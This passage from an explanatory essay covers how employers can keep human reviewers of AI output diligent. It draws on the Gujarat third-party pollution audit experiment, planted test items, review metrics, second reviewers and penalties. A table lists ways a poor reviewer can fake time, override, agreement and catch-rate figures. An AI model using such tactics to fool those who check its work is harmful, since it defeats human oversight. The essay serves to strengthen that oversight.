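Planted items can also lead reviewers to take real cases less seriously, if they know that most alarming cases are tests. Buser and colleagues warn of a related problem at airports, where a screener may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake threat. Someone reading chatbot logs might hesitate to call for help if a suicidal message looked like another test. The employer can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that tests exist and requiring them to treat every case as real.

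### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

When problems are common, an employer can learn a lot by redoing a sample of the work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this as part of a larger reform in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who was supposed to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. Plants chose their own auditors and reported paying them about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Officially, an auditor caught cheating could lose their certification, but hardly anyone checked their work.

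The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old rules. For the other 233, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
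- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the paper's estimates.

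| Source of the reading | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Independent re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, the average pollution level auditors reported was about 0.1 standard deviations higher, and underreporting, measured against the re-checks, fell by nearly 70%.

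Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. They were evidently able to do honest audits, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the false reports. But this is not evidence of aversion either, since the auditors had financial reasons to skip the work and please the client.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the fall depends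 partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also caution that auditors might have started to collude with the engineers who re-checked their work if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

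According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, Gujarat introduced random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in January 2015. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

### What could carry over to AI

Random assignment would suit transcript review, where the team that built a system should not choose who examines it, but not a programmer who approves their own agent's commands. A central budget could prevent the team that wants its product approved from controlling reviewers' pay and promotion. Reviewers need adequate time as well as an adequate fee, since an employer who allows 40 seconds for a transcript that takes ten minutes to read is paying for an approval without a review.

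Re-checking a transcript is easier in one way than re-checking a factory, because the transcript does not change between readings. But two sensible people may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable, whereas pollution can be measured with an instrument. Re-checks also reveal little when errors are rare. In Gujarat, 44% of the re-checked readings under the old rules were over the limit, but a random sample of an AI agent's approved actions may contain no dangerous ones. Planted errors are more useful in such cases, and Yin and colleagues showed in theory that paying reviewers to catch them can sustain effort however reliable the AI becomes.

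The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that acted on the auditors' reports. The statistics tutors described earlier reported a chatbot's mistakes for weeks before anything changed, and paying them for accuracy would not have shortened that delay.

### Signs of real review, and how to fake them

Planting errors and repeating reviews both cost money, so employers often rely on figures they already have, even though a poor reviewer can score well on any of them.

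| Sign | What a good figure seems to show | How a poor reviewer can achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | The reviewer read the case | Leave it open and do something else |
| Override rate, the share of AI outputs changed or rejected | The reviewer thinks independently | Reject a few outputs at random |
| Agreement between reviewers | They share a sound standard | Approve everything, or copy the AI |
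| Catch rate on planted items | The reviewer finds errors | Recognise the planted items, or flag everything |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. But mammogram readers in England got a quarter faster over a long session without clearly missing more cancers. Review time is most informative when it is extremely short, since nobody can read a 20-page trace in three seconds.

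Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a reviewer rejects 30 at random. Their 3% override rate looks healthy, but they stop an average of only 0.3 dangerous requests. A falling override rate could mean either that the reviewer is giving in or that the AI is improving. Comparing the rates at the start and end of one shift helps distinguish the two, provided the cases come in random order.

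High agreement between reviewers means little when nearly every answer is the same. Two reviewers who each approve 99% of requests at random will agree 98% of the time. Statistics that correct for chance agreement would detect this, but they would not detect two reviewers who both follow the AI's recommendation.

A catch rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. The airport's data lacked one because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized liquids. Some systems avoid this problem by inserting pictures of complete bags, including harmless ones. An employer could similarly plant faultless outputs among the faulty ones, then calculate the sensitivity and criterion described in the first section.

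Software can also record what a reviewer opened. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did this with an AI model that checked short financial reports. The model could see a company's accounts only by looking up one line at a time, so the number of lookups measured how much it checked. An interface for people could do something similar by keeping parts of a trace folded until the reviewer opens them. The record would reveal a reviewer who opened nothing, but not one who clicked through every part without reading.

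Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are judged by it. It is probably safer to use time and override rates as hints about where to plant more errors than to base pay on them. Results on planted items are harder to fake, as long as the employer keeps replacing the items.

### When a second reviewer helps

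Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reviewer working alone misses 30% of errors. Two such reviewers would together miss only 9% if their misses were independent. But a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved the case may look less carefully, and the first may relax because someone else will check. If the first then misses 50% of errors and the second misses 80% of what gets through, together they miss 40%, more than the one careful reviewer would miss alone.

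*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which a lawyer's filing cited decisions that did not exist. The trial court did not notice and relied on them in its order, which a higher court later set aside. The lawyer and the trial court may each have relied on the other to check the citations, or they may have shared a weakness for citations that look plausible. One case can't show which explanation is right.

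Reviewers with different weaknesses can catch many more errors together than any one of them alone. In Litvak's test, the AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71. An error counted as caught if any system found it, and pooling results this way would normally increase false alarms too.

The employer can keep reviews independent by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has made theirs, and can record what each one catches. If only a random share of cases goes to a second reviewer, and the first doesn't know which ones, the first has no reason to count on a colleague. For rare actions that could do serious harm, it makes more sense to have two people review every case.

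### Penalties and blame

European Union rules require extra training for airport screeners who catch too few fake threats, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Such rules punish bad luck when reviewers are tested on only a few planted items. A reviewer who catches 90% in the long run still has a 7% chance of catching seven or fewer out of ten. If an employer tested 100 such reviewers this way every month and disciplined anyone who scored below 80%, it would discipline about seven of them each month because of chance.

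Harsh penalties also do little if nobody looks for violations. Auditors in Gujarat could lose their certification under the old rules, yet false reports were routine. The reform made it much more likely that someone would discover a false reading.

Blame is unfair when the overseer could not have prevented the failure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies tell users to check an AI's output but give them almost no effective way to do so, which leaves the burden almost entirely on the user. The physicians in the heart-sound trial, for example, had been given a false accuracy figure for a failing system. Punishing them for trusting it would not have given the next physician better information.

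An employer can avoid much of this unfairness by judging what the reviewer did with the information and time available. A reviewer who approves a payment without opening the required invoice is at fault even if the payment was legitimate, while one who misses a forged invoice that looked genuine may not be. Applying the same standard to careful reviews that find nothing would also help counter the outcome effect seen among auditors. Otherwise reviewers may protect themselves by flagging everything or avoiding the cases most likely to go wrong.

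### Whether monitoring adds to aversion

Software that records every pause and click could make an already unpleasant job worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe such monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. Activity monitoring kept the TikTok moderator described earlier refreshing an empty queue. In the second section's model, constant monitoring would make effort more unpleasant, so part of any bonus for careful review would only offset that.

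Planted items can also increase distress directly, since adding 50 abusive passages to every 1,000 cases gives reviewers 50 more to read. An employer could avoid this by replacing some of the real abusive cases with old ones of the same kind, but somebody else would then have to review the replaced cases.

However, people may welcome a check that tells them how they are doing. The statistics tutors wanted more frequent comments on their work, and airport screeners would get almost no feedback without fake threats. A planted error also gives a bored reviewer something to find.

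Both views are plausible, because a planted item can serve as practice or as a trap. Much probably depends on who sees the result and what happens next. An employer could show individual scores only to the reviewer, give managers the team's average, and use a miss to prompt a break or a change of task. Managers would then find it harder to identify a reviewer who never reads anything. If the team's average fell badly, the employer could look at individual scores under rules that reviewers already knew, once there had been enough planted items to rule out bad luck.
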